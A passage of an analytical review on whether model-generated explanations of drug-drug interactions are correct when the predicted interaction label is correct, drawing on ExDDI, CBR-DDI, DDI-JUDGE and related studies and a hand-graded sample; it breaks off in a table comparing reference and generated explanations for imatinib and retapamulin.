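# Can Generated Explanations of Drug Interactions Be Trusted as Evidence? Explanation Correctness and Label Correctness Compared

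## What does an explanation claim beyond the interaction label?

A drug-drug interaction is a change in one drug's effect caused by taking another drug with it. Doctors sometimes want this change, as when they give certain antibiotics with clavulanic acid because the combination works better, but more often it is a hazard. In *DDInter*, the paper describing an open database of the same name, Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2021) cite estimates that interactions may contribute to up to 30% of all reported adverse drug events, and that about 15% of older adults on several medicines are at risk of a major interaction.

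The 1,833 drugs in the first release of DDInter make nearly 1.7 million possible pairs, too many to test in a laboratory, so researchers have built models that predict whether two drugs interact. Most of these models return only a categorical label for the presence, type or severity of an interaction. Some also generate a written explanation of why the two drugs do or do not interact, which the literature also calls a "rationale". In *ExDDI*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2024) trained models to produce both from the chemical structures of the two drugs, hoping that researchers would use the explanations and their own expertise to judge whether a prediction was plausible.

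An explanation can serve as evidence only if it is itself sound. A two-sentence account of the pharmacology can be wrong in five or six ways, compared with one for a yes-or-no label, and most of those errors would not change the label.

### Two kinds of interaction

In a pharmacokinetic interaction, one drug changes how the body absorbs, distributes, metabolizes (breaks down) or excretes another. DDInter's annotation guide gives an example of each. Omeprazole makes the stomach less acidic, so the body absorbs the antifungal itraconazole poorly. Aspirin can displace methotrexate, which is toxic to the blood at high levels, from the plasma proteins that carry it. The antifungal ketoconazole slows the breakdown of lovastatin. Probenecid keeps the kidneys from secreting penicillin, and doctors have used this effect to keep penicillin levels up.

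A pharmacodynamic interaction changes the drugs' combined effect at the site of action, even though the amount of each drug in the body can stay the same. Benzodiazepines and opioids both depress breathing, and together they can cause coma and death. Propranolol blocks the receptors through which isoproterenol opens the airways, so the two work against each other. DDInter classifies the first interaction as synergy and the second as antagonism.

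Most interactions recorded in the DDInter database are pharmacodynamic. Xiong and colleagues classify 46.5% of the entries as synergy and 8.0% as antagonism, compared with 17.8% as metabolism. But among interactions found in patients, metabolism accounts for up to 40%, according to the DDInter guide.

### One pair, five claims

Clarithromycin is an antibiotic, and simvastatin is a statin, which lowers cholesterol. The liver extracts so much of a swallowed dose of simvastatin that less than 5% reaches the general circulation. Clarithromycin blocks CYP3A4, the enzyme that breaks simvastatin down. Simvastatin then breaks down more slowly, so its level in the blood rises, which increases the risk of muscle damage. In the severe form, rhabdomyolysis, the contents of dying muscle can injure the kidneys and occasionally kill the patient. The US drug regulator, the FDA, rules out the combination.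 Its *Highlights of Prescribing Information* for simvastatin, revised in August 2023, advises suspending simvastatin if a patient cannot avoid a strong CYP3A4 inhibitor such as clarithromycin.

The effect is large. Jacobson (2004), in *Comparative pharmacokinetic interaction profiles of pravastatin, simvastatin, and atorvastatin*, reported on healthy subjects who took each statin with and without an inhibitor. Clarithromycin raised exposure (the area under the curve of blood concentration against time) tenfold for simvastatin and twelvefold for simvastatin acid, its active form. These results call for some caution because Bristol-Myers Squibb, which sold the rival drug pravastatin, paid for the work. But the FDA document gives very similar figures for the related antibiotic telithromycin, about ninefold and twelvefold, and notes that they could be representative of clarithromycin.

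A good explanation of this pair is only a sentence or two long, and a pharmacist would read it as one thought. But it contains at least five claims, and a reader can check each one separately.

| Claim | Evidence for this pair | A false version |
|---|---|---|
| Inhibitor: clarithromycin blocks CYP3A4 | FDA lists it as a strong inhibitor | Clarithromycin speeds CYP3A4 up |
| Substrate: CYP3A4 breaks down simvastatin | FDA section on metabolism | Some other enzyme breaks it down |
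| Direction: clarithromycin acts on simvastatin | In 12 volunteers, simvastatin did not affect the breakdown of two other CYP3A4 substrates (FDA) | Simvastatin acts on clarithromycin |
| Change in level: simvastatin rises | Tenfold rise in exposure (Jacobson) | Simvastatin falls |
| Clinical consequence: more risk of muscle damage | FDA warning and contraindication | The main danger is untreated cholesterol |

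The label "interaction" does not settle any of the five. The FDA document covers several other drugs that also interact with simvastatin, but in different ways. Simvastatin may raise the level of the heart drug digoxin. Simvastatin and the antibiotic daptomycin can each damage muscle when taken alone, and the risks may add up without any enzyme being involved. Fenofibrate, another lipid-lowering drug, cut exposure to simvastatin acid by about a third, but the FDA still warns of more muscle damage because drugs in fenofibrate's class can cause that damage by themselves. A model that answered "interaction" for clarithromycin and these three drugs, and gave the clarithromycin explanation each time, would have a perfect label score but would be right about the pharmacology only for clarithromycin.

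For some drug pairs, the interaction label is better established than the mechanism. The FDA forbids combining simvastatin with the immunosuppressant cyclosporine, but says the mechanism is not fully understood. It presumes that blocked CYP3A4, a blocked transport protein, or both are partly responsible. A generated explanation that named CYP3A4 as the established cause would overstate what is known, even though the interaction label is undisputed.

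Even for clarithromycin, the five claims are incomplete. *Atorvastatin or Lovastatin or Simvastatin + Clarithromycin*, a decision table for pharmacists by Malone, Horn and colleagues, adds that clarithromycin also blocks OATP1B1, a transporter that carries statins into the liver. Jacobson found that clarithromycin almost doubled pravastatin levels, while other CYP3A4 inhibitors left them essentially unchanged, which suggests a second route. An explanation that mentions only the enzyme is therefore true but incomplete, and anyone who grades it has to decide whether the omission counts as an error.

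The extra claims also contain most of the practical information. If the problem is a blocked enzyme, a statin that does not depend on that enzyme should be much safer. The evidence supports this, since pravastatin levels nearly double while simvastatin levels rise tenfold. If the problem were simply that both drugs can damage muscle, the explanation would not give this reason to switch statins.

### What a label can contain, and where the answers come from

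Labels for the type of interaction carry more information than yes-or-no labels, which are the coarsest kind. Sun and colleagues describe a scheme from earlier work that reduces a sentence about a pair to four items: the two drugs, the thing affected (such as metabolism, blood concentration or efficacy), and whether it goes up or down. For the example pair, the type might be "metabolism of simvastatin decreases". If the scheme preserves which drug is which, this label gives the direction of the interaction and part of the mechanism, but leaves out CYP3A4 and the muscle damage. A type such as "blood concentration of simvastatin increases" gives even less of the mechanism, since better absorption or slower excretion would produce the same result.

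The number of interaction types depends on who prepared the data. The earlier work had 65, and the version described in *A comprehensive review of deep learning-based approaches for drug–drug interaction prediction* has 86. Sun and colleagues ran the script that had produced 65 types on their own data and got 257.

Severity labels guide treatment decisions. In DDInter, a major interaction is life-threatening or needs medical intervention to prevent serious harm, a moderate one may worsen the patient's disease or require a change of therapy, and a minor one usually requires no change. *Potential drug-drug interactions in hospitalized patients with acute coronary syndrome* describes a separate risk rating in the commercial Lexi-Interact software, which runs from A (no known interaction) to X (avoid the combination). None of these ratings includes a mechanism. *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug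 Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy* compared three databases and found that they often rated the same pair differently.

Two databases supply most of the accepted answers, both for labels and for explanations. *DrugBank 5.0* (Wishart, Feunang and colleagues, 2017) presents the larger one, DrugBank, as a general source on drugs, their mechanisms, their targets and their interactions. Sun and colleagues count about 2.8 million interactions among 4,400 drug entries in DrugBank, but its open download gives only a brief statement for each pair, mostly about the effect. That statement is enough to derive a type label, but it offers little for training a model to explain interactions or for checking the model's explanations.

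DDInter has fewer pairs and longer texts. Xiong and colleagues drew on 9,460 papers and product documents, extracted much of the material by semi-automated text mining, and had at least two pharmacists review each entry, with a third to settle conflicts. A pair's page gives a severity level, a description of the mechanism, management advice and the sources. The database had 236,834 interactions in its first release and now has 302,516.

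But the 236,834 interactions shared only 5,560 distinct mechanism descriptions, an average of more than forty interactions per description. Where a source document named a class of drugs, Xiong and colleagues expanded the class into individual pairs, so many of the descriptions are general statements about, for example, "inhibitors of CYP450 3A4", with the particular drug's name inserted. About 18% of the entries had no mechanism category or severity level, many because they came from an article without mechanism descriptions.

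Researchers who score a generated explanation against one of these curated texts use that text as the reference explanation. The more detail the reference contains, the more the comparison can reveal. MecDDI's *Drug General Information*, an entry in a smaller database devoted to mechanisms, describes the example pair as "Decreased metabolism of Simvastatin caused by Clarithromycin mediated inhibition of CYP450 enzyme". This sentence gives the inhibitor, the substrate and the direction. But CYP450 is a family of enzymes, so a generated explanation that named the wrong member of the family would not contradict it.

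### Correct, supported, faithful

People who ask whether they can trust an explanation may mean any of three properties. Explanation correctness means that the stated mechanism, direction and consequence are true of the drug pair. Support means that the sources or data the explanation cites exist and back up its claims. Faithfulness means that the explanation describes what the model's prediction actually depended on. An explanation can have some of these properties and lack others, as a few invented cases show. In each case, the model correctly labels the pair clarithromycin and simvastatin as "interaction".

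Suppose a pharmacy leaflet mistakenly says that simvastatin inhibits CYP3A4 and raises clarithromycin levels. A model with access to the leaflet predicts an interaction based on that statement and writes, "Simvastatin inhibits CYP3A4, so clarithromycin accumulates, according to the pharmacy leaflet." The explanation is supported because the leaflet contains the statement, and faithful because the prediction depended on it, but it is incorrect because the leaflet is wrong.

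Another model derives its label from a table of enzymes and the drugs they break down, so altering the entries for CYP3A4 changes the label. Its explanation reads, "Clarithromycin inhibits CYP3A4, which breaks down simvastatin, so simvastatin rises and can damage muscle. A 2011 trial in 412 patients confirmed this." The pharmacology is right and the enzyme account matches what the model used, so the explanation fails only on support, because the trial does not exist.

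A final model gives the same enzyme explanation and cites the FDA's prescribing information, which supports it. But this model predicts "interaction" for every pair that includes clarithromycin, whether the other drug is simvastatin or anything else. Its explanation is correct and supported but unfaithful, because the model did not use that reasoning to make its prediction.

How much the last failure matters depends on what the reader uses the explanation for. It doesn't affect a pharmacist who only wants to know how these two drugs interact. But a developer who takes the text as evidence that the model can reason about enzymes, and so trusts it on a new antibiotic, has made a serious mistake.

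Support and correctness are easier to confuse because, in practice, people check whether an explanation is correct by looking things up. As the leaflet shows, they differ because an explanation can match its cited source and still be wrong if the source is wrong. A true explanation can also cite a source that doesn't exist.

### Right label, wrong explanation

A label is correct when it matches the accepted answer for that drug pair. The explanation can also be correct or incorrect, so there are four possible outcomes, illustrated here with invented outputs for the same pair.

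| | Explanation right | Explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Label right** | "Interaction. Clarithromycin blocks CYP3A4, so simvastatin rises and can damage muscle." | "Interaction. Simvastatin blocks CYP3A4, so clarithromycin rises." |
| **Label wrong** | "Minor interaction. Clarithromycin blocks CYP3A4, so simvastatin rises and can damage muscle." | "No interaction. The two drugs have nothing to do with the same enzyme." |

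The relevant cell is the upper right, which holds drug pairs with a correct label and a wrong explanation. Label accuracy counts these pairs as successes. An average explanation score counts them as errors, but combines them with the errors in the lower right cell, where the wrong label already reveals the mistake. Finding out how many pairs fall in the upper right cell requires judging both the label and the explanation for each pair.

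An explanation can get four claims right and the fifth wrong. Under the definition above, mechanism, direction and consequence must all be true, so one false claim among them puts the explanation in the table's right-hand column. The table works less well for pairs that do not interact, because databases have no mechanism text for them. Sun and colleagues filled this gap with a template that briefly describes each drug and then states that there are no known direct interactions. A model can reproduce this template without using any pharmacology of interactions.

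Their paper also includes real examples that belong in the upper right cell. One of their models correctly predicted an interaction between the cancer drug imatinib and the antibiotic retapamulin, neither of which had appeared in its training data. According to the reference explanation, drugs that block CYP3A4 may raise the level of retapamulin, but the dose needs no adjustment because so little of this skin treatment enters the blood. In the generated explanation, retapamulin is instead taken by mouth, blocks CYP3A4 and raises the levels of other drugs. The text also includes percentages from a study of "tablets", which presumably belong to another drug in the training data. Sun and colleagues graded it as not an exact match but still relevant, which fairly describes its topic but doesn't show that the direction of the interaction is reversed.

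A second case is harder to judge. Diazoxide lowers blood pressure, and ertugliflozin is a diabetes drug. The reference explanation is that ertugliflozin removes fluid from the body and so adds to the fall in blood pressure. The model wrote instead that diazoxide can raise blood sugar and so undermine diabetes drugs. Sun and colleagues used this as their example of an irrelevant explanation. But diazoxide does raise blood sugar, which ertugliflozin is meant to lower, so the generated text may well describe a second, real interaction between the two drugs. The generated explanation differs from the reference, but deciding whether it is wrong requires pharmacological knowledge that the reference doesn't contain.

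## How can a model get the label right and the explanation wrong?

The model that reversed the retapamulin interaction had learned to imitate database texts one word at a time. Its training did not test whether a sentence was true of the two drugs, so a false explanation could appear beside a correct label. How this happens depends on where a system gets its label and whether it writes the explanation before or after the label.

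### One decoder, label first

Sun and colleagues built five versions of their system, ExDDI. Each receives only the two drugs' structures, written as SMILES strings, which represent a molecule's atoms and bonds as a line of characters (ethanol is "CCO"). The input leaves out names, enzymes and targets because researchers may not yet know a new drug's enzymes or targets. When a trained version's explanation includes the enzyme CYP3A4, it is relying on links between structures and phrases in its training data.

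The simplest version, ExDDI-S2S, has two parts. An encoder turns the strings into vectors, and a decoder then writes the output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Sun and colleagues started from MolT5, a model with 220 million parameters that had already learned to translate between molecules and descriptions. They replaced the drug names in the reference explanations with "DRUG1" and "DRUG2", and trained the decoder to write "positive" or "negative" and then the explanation. Training lowers this loss:

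$$\mathcal{L}_{gen} = -\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p\left(y_t^{(i)} \mid \mathbf{x}^{(i)}, \mathbf{y}_{<t}^{(i)}, \Theta\right)$$

Here **x** is the input for one of the N drug pairs, y<sub>t</sub> is token t of the target text, **y**<sub><t</sub> is everything before it, T is the length of the target text, and Θ stands for the model's parameters. The loss is low when the model gives each token of the target text a high probability, given the tokens before it.

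The label is one token in this sum, while the explanation can contribute dozens. Each mention of "DRUG1" is also only one token or a few. Swapping the two drugs throughout an explanation reverses the direction of the interaction, but nearly all the other tokens still match the reference.

The decoder writes "positive" before it writes any of the explanation, so the explanation cannot have influenced the label. The label does influence the explanation, because the decoder learns to write whatever text usually follows "positive" for structures like these.

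Half of the data consists of drug pairs with no recorded interaction. For these pairs, the decoder learns to fill in a template consisting of two drug descriptions and the fixed sentence "There were no known direct interactions reported between them." Once it has written "negative", the two descriptions are the only part it can still get wrong. In a hand-checked sample of pairs with one unfamiliar drug, the models often labelled non-interacting pairs correctly but described only one of the drugs accurately.

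### A separate classifier

Sun and colleagues worried that writing text might distract the model from the classification. ExDDI-MT therefore adds a classifier that reads the encoder's vectors directly:

$$\hat{l} = \mathrm{Sigmoid}\Big(\sum_{ij}\mathbf{h}_i^a\,\mathbf{M}\,(\mathbf{h}_j^b)^\top\Big)$$

Each **h**<sup>a</sup> is a vector for one piece of the first drug's string, and each **h**<sup>b</sup> is a vector for one piece of the second's. The matrix **M**, which the model learns, turns every combination of pieces into a score. The classifier adds up the scores, and the sigmoid function squeezes the total into a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability of an interaction. A standard cross-entropy loss compares this estimate with the true label *l* (1 for an interaction, 0 for none), and training minimises the sum of the two losses:

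$$\mathcal{L}_{pred} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[l_i\log\hat{l}_i + (1-l_i)\log(1-\hat{l}_i)\big], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{MT} = \mathcal{L}_{gen} + \mathcal{L}_{pred}$$

Neither term compares the text with the classifier's answer. The classifier can learn to separate interacting from non-interacting pairs while the decoder learns little about mechanisms, and only their shared encoder connects them.

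This design also produces two labels, one from the classifier and one from the decoder, and they can disagree. ExDDI-MTS removes the disagreement by using the same trained model but making the decoder start from the classifier's label. The explanation then always supports the label, even when the label is wrong. For example, the databases record no interaction between artesunate, a malaria drug, and dabrafenib, a cancer drug. ExDDI-MTS predicted one and generated an explanation that CYP3A4 inhibitors may raise the levels of artesunate "and lumefantrine". Lumefantrine was not part of the query, so the sentence probably came from a training text about a combination product.

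### Copying the nearest known pair

ExDDI-RV involves no training. It describes each drug by a fingerprint, a checklist of chemical substructures, and measures similarity as the number of substructures two drugs share divided by the number found in either. For each drug in the query, it finds the 50 most similar drugs in the training set, which gives 2,500 candidate pairs. It multiplies the two similarities to score each pair, drops the pairs that are not in the training data, and copies the label and explanation of the highest-scoring pair that remains.

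A model may copy an explanation that is true of a known drug pair but wrong for the pair in the query. Suppose the query is clarithromycin and pravastatin, and the nearest known pair is clarithromycin and simvastatin. The copied label, "interaction", is right, but the copied explanation gives CYP3A4 as the cause. Jacobson's results suggest that CYP3A4 is not the main cause for pravastatin.

The fifth version, ExDDI-IC, gives GPT-3.5 the five nearest pairs, with their labels and explanations, as worked examples. The prompt requires a yes or no answer first, then an explanation.

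### Language models that choose from a list

Newer systems give a general language model more information and let it reason before it answers. *Case-Based Reasoning Enhances the Predictive Power of LLMs in Drug-Drug Interaction* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes CBR-DDI, which stores known drug pairs, each with a mechanism written by a language model. For a new pair, it retrieves five similar cases and facts from a biomedical database, such as which enzymes each drug binds. A graph neural network, a model trained on the links in that database, narrows the possible interaction types to between three and ten and gives each a probability. The language model then writes a mechanism and picks a type.

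CBR-DDI's correct labels come largely from its graph network, which writes no explanations. For pairs with one new drug, EmerGNN, the published network that CBR-DDI builds on, chose the right interaction type out of 86 in 68.1% of cases without a language model. CBR-DDI reached 68.5% with a small language model and 71.4% with a larger one.

CBR-DDI can also preserve wrong explanations. When it adds a new case to its store, it compares the label with the accepted answer and sends the case for revision if they differ. A case with the right label but the wrong mechanism passes this check, and the system can then retrieve it as an example for later pairs. The stored explanation for the epilepsy drug fosphenytoin and the cancer drug cytarabine, for instance, relies on a guess that cytarabine binds a certain enzyme because glucosamine binds it and "resembles" cytarabine.

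Shen, Fu and Liu (2026), in *DDIAgents*, divide the work among several copies of a language model. A trained model again shortens the list of interaction types. Copies acting as a pharmacist, a pharmacokineticist and a pharmacologist each analyse the drug pair, and another copy either chooses an answer or calls for another round with different specialists.

*Improving drug-drug interaction prediction via in-context learning and judging* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents DDI-JUDGE, in which several language models answer yes or no and explain their answers. GPT-4 scores each explanation from one to five on scientific accuracy, clarity, evidence and relevance, and these scores weight the models' votes. A wrong explanation that is well argued can therefore give a vote more weight. Qi and colleagues had a score for every explanation but report only how well the final labels did.

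Their paper gives a few newly predicted interactions with reasons. For one, between the anticoagulant rivaroxaban and an antacid, it states that the anticoagulant effect may be weakened because of possible increased bleeding in patients with ulcers. But a weaker anticoagulant effect should cause less bleeding, so this explanation makes no sense even if the two drugs do interact.

| System | Source of the label | Check on the explanations |
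|---|---|---|
| ExDDI (Sun and colleagues) | Decoder, classifier, nearest pair or GPT-3.5 | Similarity to reference texts; hand grading of 20 pairs per test setting |
| CBR-DDI (Liu and colleagues) | Language model choosing from a graph network's list | One case study |
| DDI-JUDGE (Qi and colleagues) | Weighted vote of language models | GPT-4 scores, used only as weights |
| DDIAgents (Shen and colleagues) | Language models choosing from a trained model's list | GPT-4o's preference between two systems; case studies |

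Shen and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare explanations from DDIAgents with those from a rival system, MDAgents, on thoroughness, diversity, rationality and overall usefulness. For DrugBank pairs in which both drugs were new, DDIAgents won the overall comparison 69% of the time. This comparison does not measure correctness. An explanation can win on thoroughness and diversity by listing more mechanisms, whether or not they apply.

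A model can write out its reasoning and then give an answer that doesn't follow from it. Riyazat, Lelo and colleagues (2026), in *MARD*, trained a model to write several steps and then name one of seven mechanism families. In about 24–27% of drug pairs in one test, the final family was right although most of the steps pointed to a wrong one. The opposite happened in only 8–9%. These figures show how loosely the steps and the answer can be connected, but they don't measure how often explanations are wrong, because a majority vote over steps is a crude summary of an explanation.

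### Right answers without the pharmacology

A model can get some labels right by luck. On a test with equal numbers of interacting and non-interacting pairs, random guessing is right half the time. Suppose a model can work out the answer for a share *k* of the pairs and guesses the rest. Its accuracy is then *k* + (1 − *k*)/2. At 98% accuracy, only about 2% of its correct labels are lucky guesses. At 71%, *k* is 42%, and about two in five of its correct labels are lucky guesses. Real models don't divide so neatly into working out answers and guessing, but a correct label is much weaker evidence for the explanation when accuracy is modest.

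Some drugs interact with so many others that a model can often guess the label correctly from that drug alone. This shortcut works better on balanced test sets than it would in practice. The first release of DDInter recorded an interaction for about 14% of all possible pairs, so a balanced set drawn from it would keep all of those pairs and only about one in six of the rest. A drug that interacts with 900 of the other 1,832 would then appear in 900 interacting pairs and only about 150 non-interacting ones. A model that always answered "interaction" for this drug would be right about 85% of the time.

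Models appear to rely on familiar drugs. Riyazat and colleagues sorted test pairs by how often the rarer of the two drugs had appeared in training. Conventional classifiers typically scored below 50% on the rarest tenth and above 85% on the most common tenth, so a high average can hide poor performance on the drugs a reader knows least about. The gap doesn't prove that the classifiers ignored the second drug, since more examples also help a model learn real pharmacology.

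Similarity is a better guide than chance because related drugs often share mechanisms. In an example from Riyazat and colleagues, the query was the antifungal voriconazole with the cancer drug axitinib. The five nearest known pairs all combined voriconazole with another drug of axitinib's class, and all five had the same label, a change in metabolism. Copying that label gives the right answer here, but it fails for drugs like pravastatin, which has the same uses as related drugs and much of their structure but a different main route of breakdown.

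A general language model may also have been trained on text about the interaction it is asked to predict. DDI-JUDGE's new predictions include simvastatin with the antifungal fluconazole, which Qi and colleagues support with a paper from 2008. The pair was missing from their DrugBank data, but the interaction had already been published. A model that has memorized the warning can answer "yes" without working out any mechanism, though it may have memorized the mechanism too.

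Shen and colleagues argue that performance does not depend mainly on memory, because a single language model on its own did badly in their tests. It chose the right interaction type in 8.7% of pairs with one new drug and 7.3% with two. This is weak evidence, because a model can remember that two drugs interact and still fail to pick DrugBank's exact category from 86. The scores also match, to the second decimal, those Liu and colleagues had reported for a different language model on a different division of the drugs, so they may not come from the new test.

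When labels are coarse, a model can identify the right interaction type and still give the wrong explanation, because one type can cover many explanations. The interacting drug pairs in ExDDI's main training set fall into 239 types based on DrugBank's descriptions but have 4,544 distinct explanations in DDInter, an average of 19 per type. The broadest types specify only a possible increase in the risk or severity of adverse effects. Riyazat and colleagues group interactions of this general kind into one family, which accounts for 43% of the pairs in their version of DrugBank.

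Shen and colleagues' main case study has a label of this sort. DDIAgents predicted that pirfenidone, a lung drug, and teriflunomide, a multiple sclerosis drug, together increase the risk of adverse effects, and gave as its explanation that both can injure the liver. The explanation may well be right, but the label would have been equally correct if the explanation had been harm to the heart or the kidneys. Shen and colleagues say they confirmed the analysis in the literature, but the source they cite is a 2010 review whose title mentions only pirfenidone.

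When labels overlap, an answer with a correct explanation can also be marked wrong. Riyazat and colleagues show an output whose steps correctly describe how voriconazole slows the breakdown of axitinib by blocking CYP3A4. The final answer was "adverse risk" instead of "metabolism", so it counted as an error, although higher levels of a cancer drug do carry a risk of adverse effects.

### Familiar and unfamiliar drugs

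If these shortcuts matter, accuracy should fall on drugs that were not in the training data. Sun and colleagues tested this in three settings. In the easiest, the test pairs were new, but both drugs had appeared in other training pairs. In the other two, one or both drugs were absent from training. The table gives the percentage of yes/no labels that were correct. Each figure is an average over five divisions of the data, except for GPT-3.5, which they ran once.

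| Version of ExDDI | Both drugs known | One unseen | Both unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the nearest pair | 84.8 | 80.5 | 69.0 |
| Classifier trained without explanations | 97.0 | 82.6 | 69.9 |
| ExDDI-MTS, brief DrugBank texts | 97.6 | 83.7 | 70.6 |
| ExDDI-MTS, detailed DDInter texts | 97.8 | 84.1 | 71.2 |
| GPT-3.5, DDInter examples | 24.9 | 28.3 | 35.8 |

A simple method for predicting an interaction is to find the most chemically similar drug pair and copy its answer. Trained models beat this method by 13 percentage points when both drugs appeared in the training data, but the best trained model leads by only about two points when neither did. Little of what the models learned beyond chemical resemblance carried over to new drugs.

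With unseen drugs, accuracy fell more for the type of interaction than for the yes/no label. Sun and colleagues identified the type each generated explanation described by matching it to the closest DDInter text. For ExDDI-S2S trained on the detailed texts, the type was right 95% of the time with familiar drugs and 55% with two unseen drugs. The macro-averaged F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives rare types the same weight as common ones, fell from 0.76 to 0.18. The yes/no and type figures may not cover the same drug pairs, so the difference between them can't be taken as the rate of right labels with wrong types. But they suggest that on new drugs a model can often still detect an interaction when it can no longer identify its type.

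Riyazat and colleagues found a steeper fall when they retrained eleven published designs on the April 2026 release of DrugBank and scored them on the seven mechanism families, again with macro-averaged F1. ExDDI scored 0.936 on a random division of pairs, 0.511 when the test drugs were new, and 0.275 on the hardest test, of novel pairs. In that last test, no pair had both of its drugs in the training data, and so few pairs qualified that both drugs were probably new. Random guessing among seven equally common families would score about 0.14. The other designs also fell. DDIMDL, the best of the eleven on novel pairs, dropped from 0.863 to 0.400.

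This drop is not directly comparable with ExDDI's fall from 98% to 71%, because naming one of seven families is harder than answering yes or no. Riyazat and colleagues also may not have retrained the original ExDDI, since they describe it as a system that retrieves DrugBank descriptions and asks a language model for an explanation, which is not how Sun and colleagues built it. The general pattern is better supported than the ExDDI figure because all eleven designs show it.

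How researchers choose the "new" drugs also matters. Shen and colleagues held out the most recently approved drugs, which is closer to what a pharmacist faces with a new product. EmerGNN scored 68.1% on pairs with one new drug in Liu and colleagues' tests, but 29.6% in Shen and colleagues' tests.

GPT-3.5's results need a separate explanation because its accuracy was 25% on balanced data, where a model that could not interpret the molecular structures should score about 50%. Its precision and recall imply that it answered "yes" for about 20% of the interacting pairs and 70% of the non-interacting ones, so reversing every answer would have given 75% accuracy. Sun and colleagues took the results as a sign that general language models struggle with molecular structures, but that difficulty alone would not explain a score so far below chance.

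So the answers contained information about the correct labels, but tended to be the opposite of them. That information most likely came from the worked examples, since copying the nearest pair's label gives 85% accuracy. This fits the pattern across the three settings, where GPT-3.5's accuracy rises towards 50% as the drugs become less familiar and the examples less informative. The way the prompt presented the examples may have led GPT-3.5 to answer against them, or the examples may have had the wrong labels, but the published results aren't enough to tell.

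A general weakness of GPT-3.5 seems a less likely cause. GPT-3.5 had an AUC of 0.632 in Qi and colleagues' tests, which also used similar pairs as examples but included the drug names. The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random interacting pair above a random non-interacting one, so random guessing would score 0.5. The ExDDI figure of 25% is therefore poor evidence of what language models know about drug interactions.

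### Does learning to explain improve the label?

If learning to write explanations teaches a model pharmacology, its labels should also improve. Sun and colleagues conclude that detailed explanations help. ExDDI-MTS trained with DDInter texts scored 0.8 points higher than the same classifier trained without any text when both drugs were familiar, 1.5 points higher when one was unseen, and 1.3 points higher when both were.

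These gains are small. With two unseen drugs, the standard deviation of the classifier's accuracy across data splits (1.8 points) was larger than the gain. The significance test that Sun and colleagues report compares detailed texts with brief ones, and the detailed texts gave consistently better results. But they could have done so without the model learning to reason about mechanisms. A DDInter text is also a much more specific label than "interaction", and a model that has to tell thousands of texts apart gets more information from each training pair.

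A study of a different medical task found the opposite effect. In *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction*, Su, Li and colleagues (2026) trained language models to predict from health records whether a person would develop dementia within five years. Some models learned to output only the label, and others to write an explanation before the label. Across 504 combinations of settings, the average AUC was 0.734 for labels alone and about 0.60 with explanations first.

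Bad explanations were not obviously the problem, since a clinical expert rated a sample of them highly for medical accuracy and for sticking to the patient's record. When Su and colleagues put the explanations in a prompt as worked examples, without any training, the AUC rose from 0.552 to 0.648.

The order of the label and explanation made the difference. When Su and colleagues trained models on the same explanations but put the label first, the AUC recovered to 0.814 for one model and 0.788 for another, slightly above the 0.782 and 0.771 that those models reached with labels alone. They suggest that explaining first hurt performance because the language model that wrote the training explanations had already seen the correct answer, so it could pick out the facts that fitted. At test time, a model trained to explain first has to write its explanation without the answer, then base its prediction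 on an explanation that may be plausible but misleading. For instance, a history of vascular disease can make dementia sound likely, but many people with that history never develop it.

ExDDI also writes the label first, so the two studies don't conflict. They involve different tasks and models, and nobody has yet compared label-first and explanation-first training on drug interactions. But Su and colleagues' result suggests that explanations that satisfy an expert can still make a model's labels worse. If label-first training also produces better labels for drug interactions, the more accurate systems will be those whose explanations played no part in choosing the label.

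## How often do experts find a wrong explanation beside a right label?

Few researchers have graded both the label and the explanation for the same drug pair. The most detailed counts for drug interactions come from a small hand-graded sample in the ExDDI paper's appendix. Other studies graded labels and explanations separately or left the explanations ungraded, so some of the evidence has to come from studies of other medical questions.

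### Sixty graded pairs

Sun and colleagues took 20 drug pairs from each of their three test settings and compared the explanations that the five versions of ExDDI wrote for each pair with the reference explanation from DDInter. They don't say who graded the explanations or whether the graders were pharmacologists.

When a model correctly predicted an interaction, its explanation was graded as matching the reference in meaning, related to it but not matching, or irrelevant. The table pools the results for the three versions that Sun and colleagues had fine-tuned to write explanations.

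| Drugs in the pair | Interactions correctly predicted | Explanation matches | Related | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both known | 36 of 36 | 33 | 0 | 3 |
| One unseen | 16 of 24 | 6 | 9 | 1 |
| Both unseen | 13 of 27 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

With known drugs, 92% of the explanations beside a right label matched the reference. With one or two unseen drugs, only about 38% did.

The sample is smaller than it looks because all three versions explained the same drug pairs. The 36 explanations for known drugs cover only 12 pairs. Each version produced one irrelevant explanation, and all three may concern the same pair. ExDDI-MT and ExDDI-MTS are also the same trained model, but only ExDDI-MTS uses the classifier's label.

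On pairs with unseen drugs, using the classifier's label raised the number of correctly predicted interactions from eight to eleven. The number of matching explanations stayed at three and related ones at four, but irrelevant ones rose from one to four. The classifier seems to have detected three more interactions, for which the decoder produced only irrelevant explanations. Three cases are too few to establish a rate, but they show that labels can improve without the explanations improving.

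The version that copies the nearest known pair shows a similar gap. With known drugs, it correctly predicted 11 of the 12 interactions, almost as many as the trained models. But only six of its 11 explanations matched the reference, while four were related and one was irrelevant. For each trained model, 11 of 12 matched. GPT-3.5 correctly predicted only six interactions across all three settings, and one of its explanations matched.

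For pairs correctly labelled as non-interacting, the graders checked the two drug descriptions that fill the template. The fine-tuned models described both drugs correctly in 24 of 24 cases when both were known, 4 of 36 when one was unseen, and none of 26 when both were unseen. ExDDI-MTS, for example, described sucralfate, which treats stomach ulcers, as a drug for bladder pain, then correctly stated that it has no known interaction with naloxegol, a constipation drug. This error doesn't belong in a count of wrong mechanisms, because it is about what a drug is. But a model that misidentifies a drug has little basis for ruling out an interaction.

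### What a "related" explanation can get wrong

Of the 29 explanations that accompany a correctly predicted interaction with an unseen drug, 13 received the grade "related." This grade is hard to interpret because an explanation can be related to the reference whether it is true but incomplete or false. Sun and colleagues illustrate the grade with the reversed explanation for imatinib and retapamulin. The table breaks that explanation into the same five claims as the clarithromycin example.

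| Claim | Reference explanation | Generated explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Inhibitor | Imatinib | Retapamulin |
| Substrate | Retapamulin | Other drugs that CYP3A4 breaks down, which would include imatinib |
| Direction | Imatinib acts on retapamulin | Retapamulin acts on imatinib |
| Change in level | Retapamulin may rise | Imatinib may rise |
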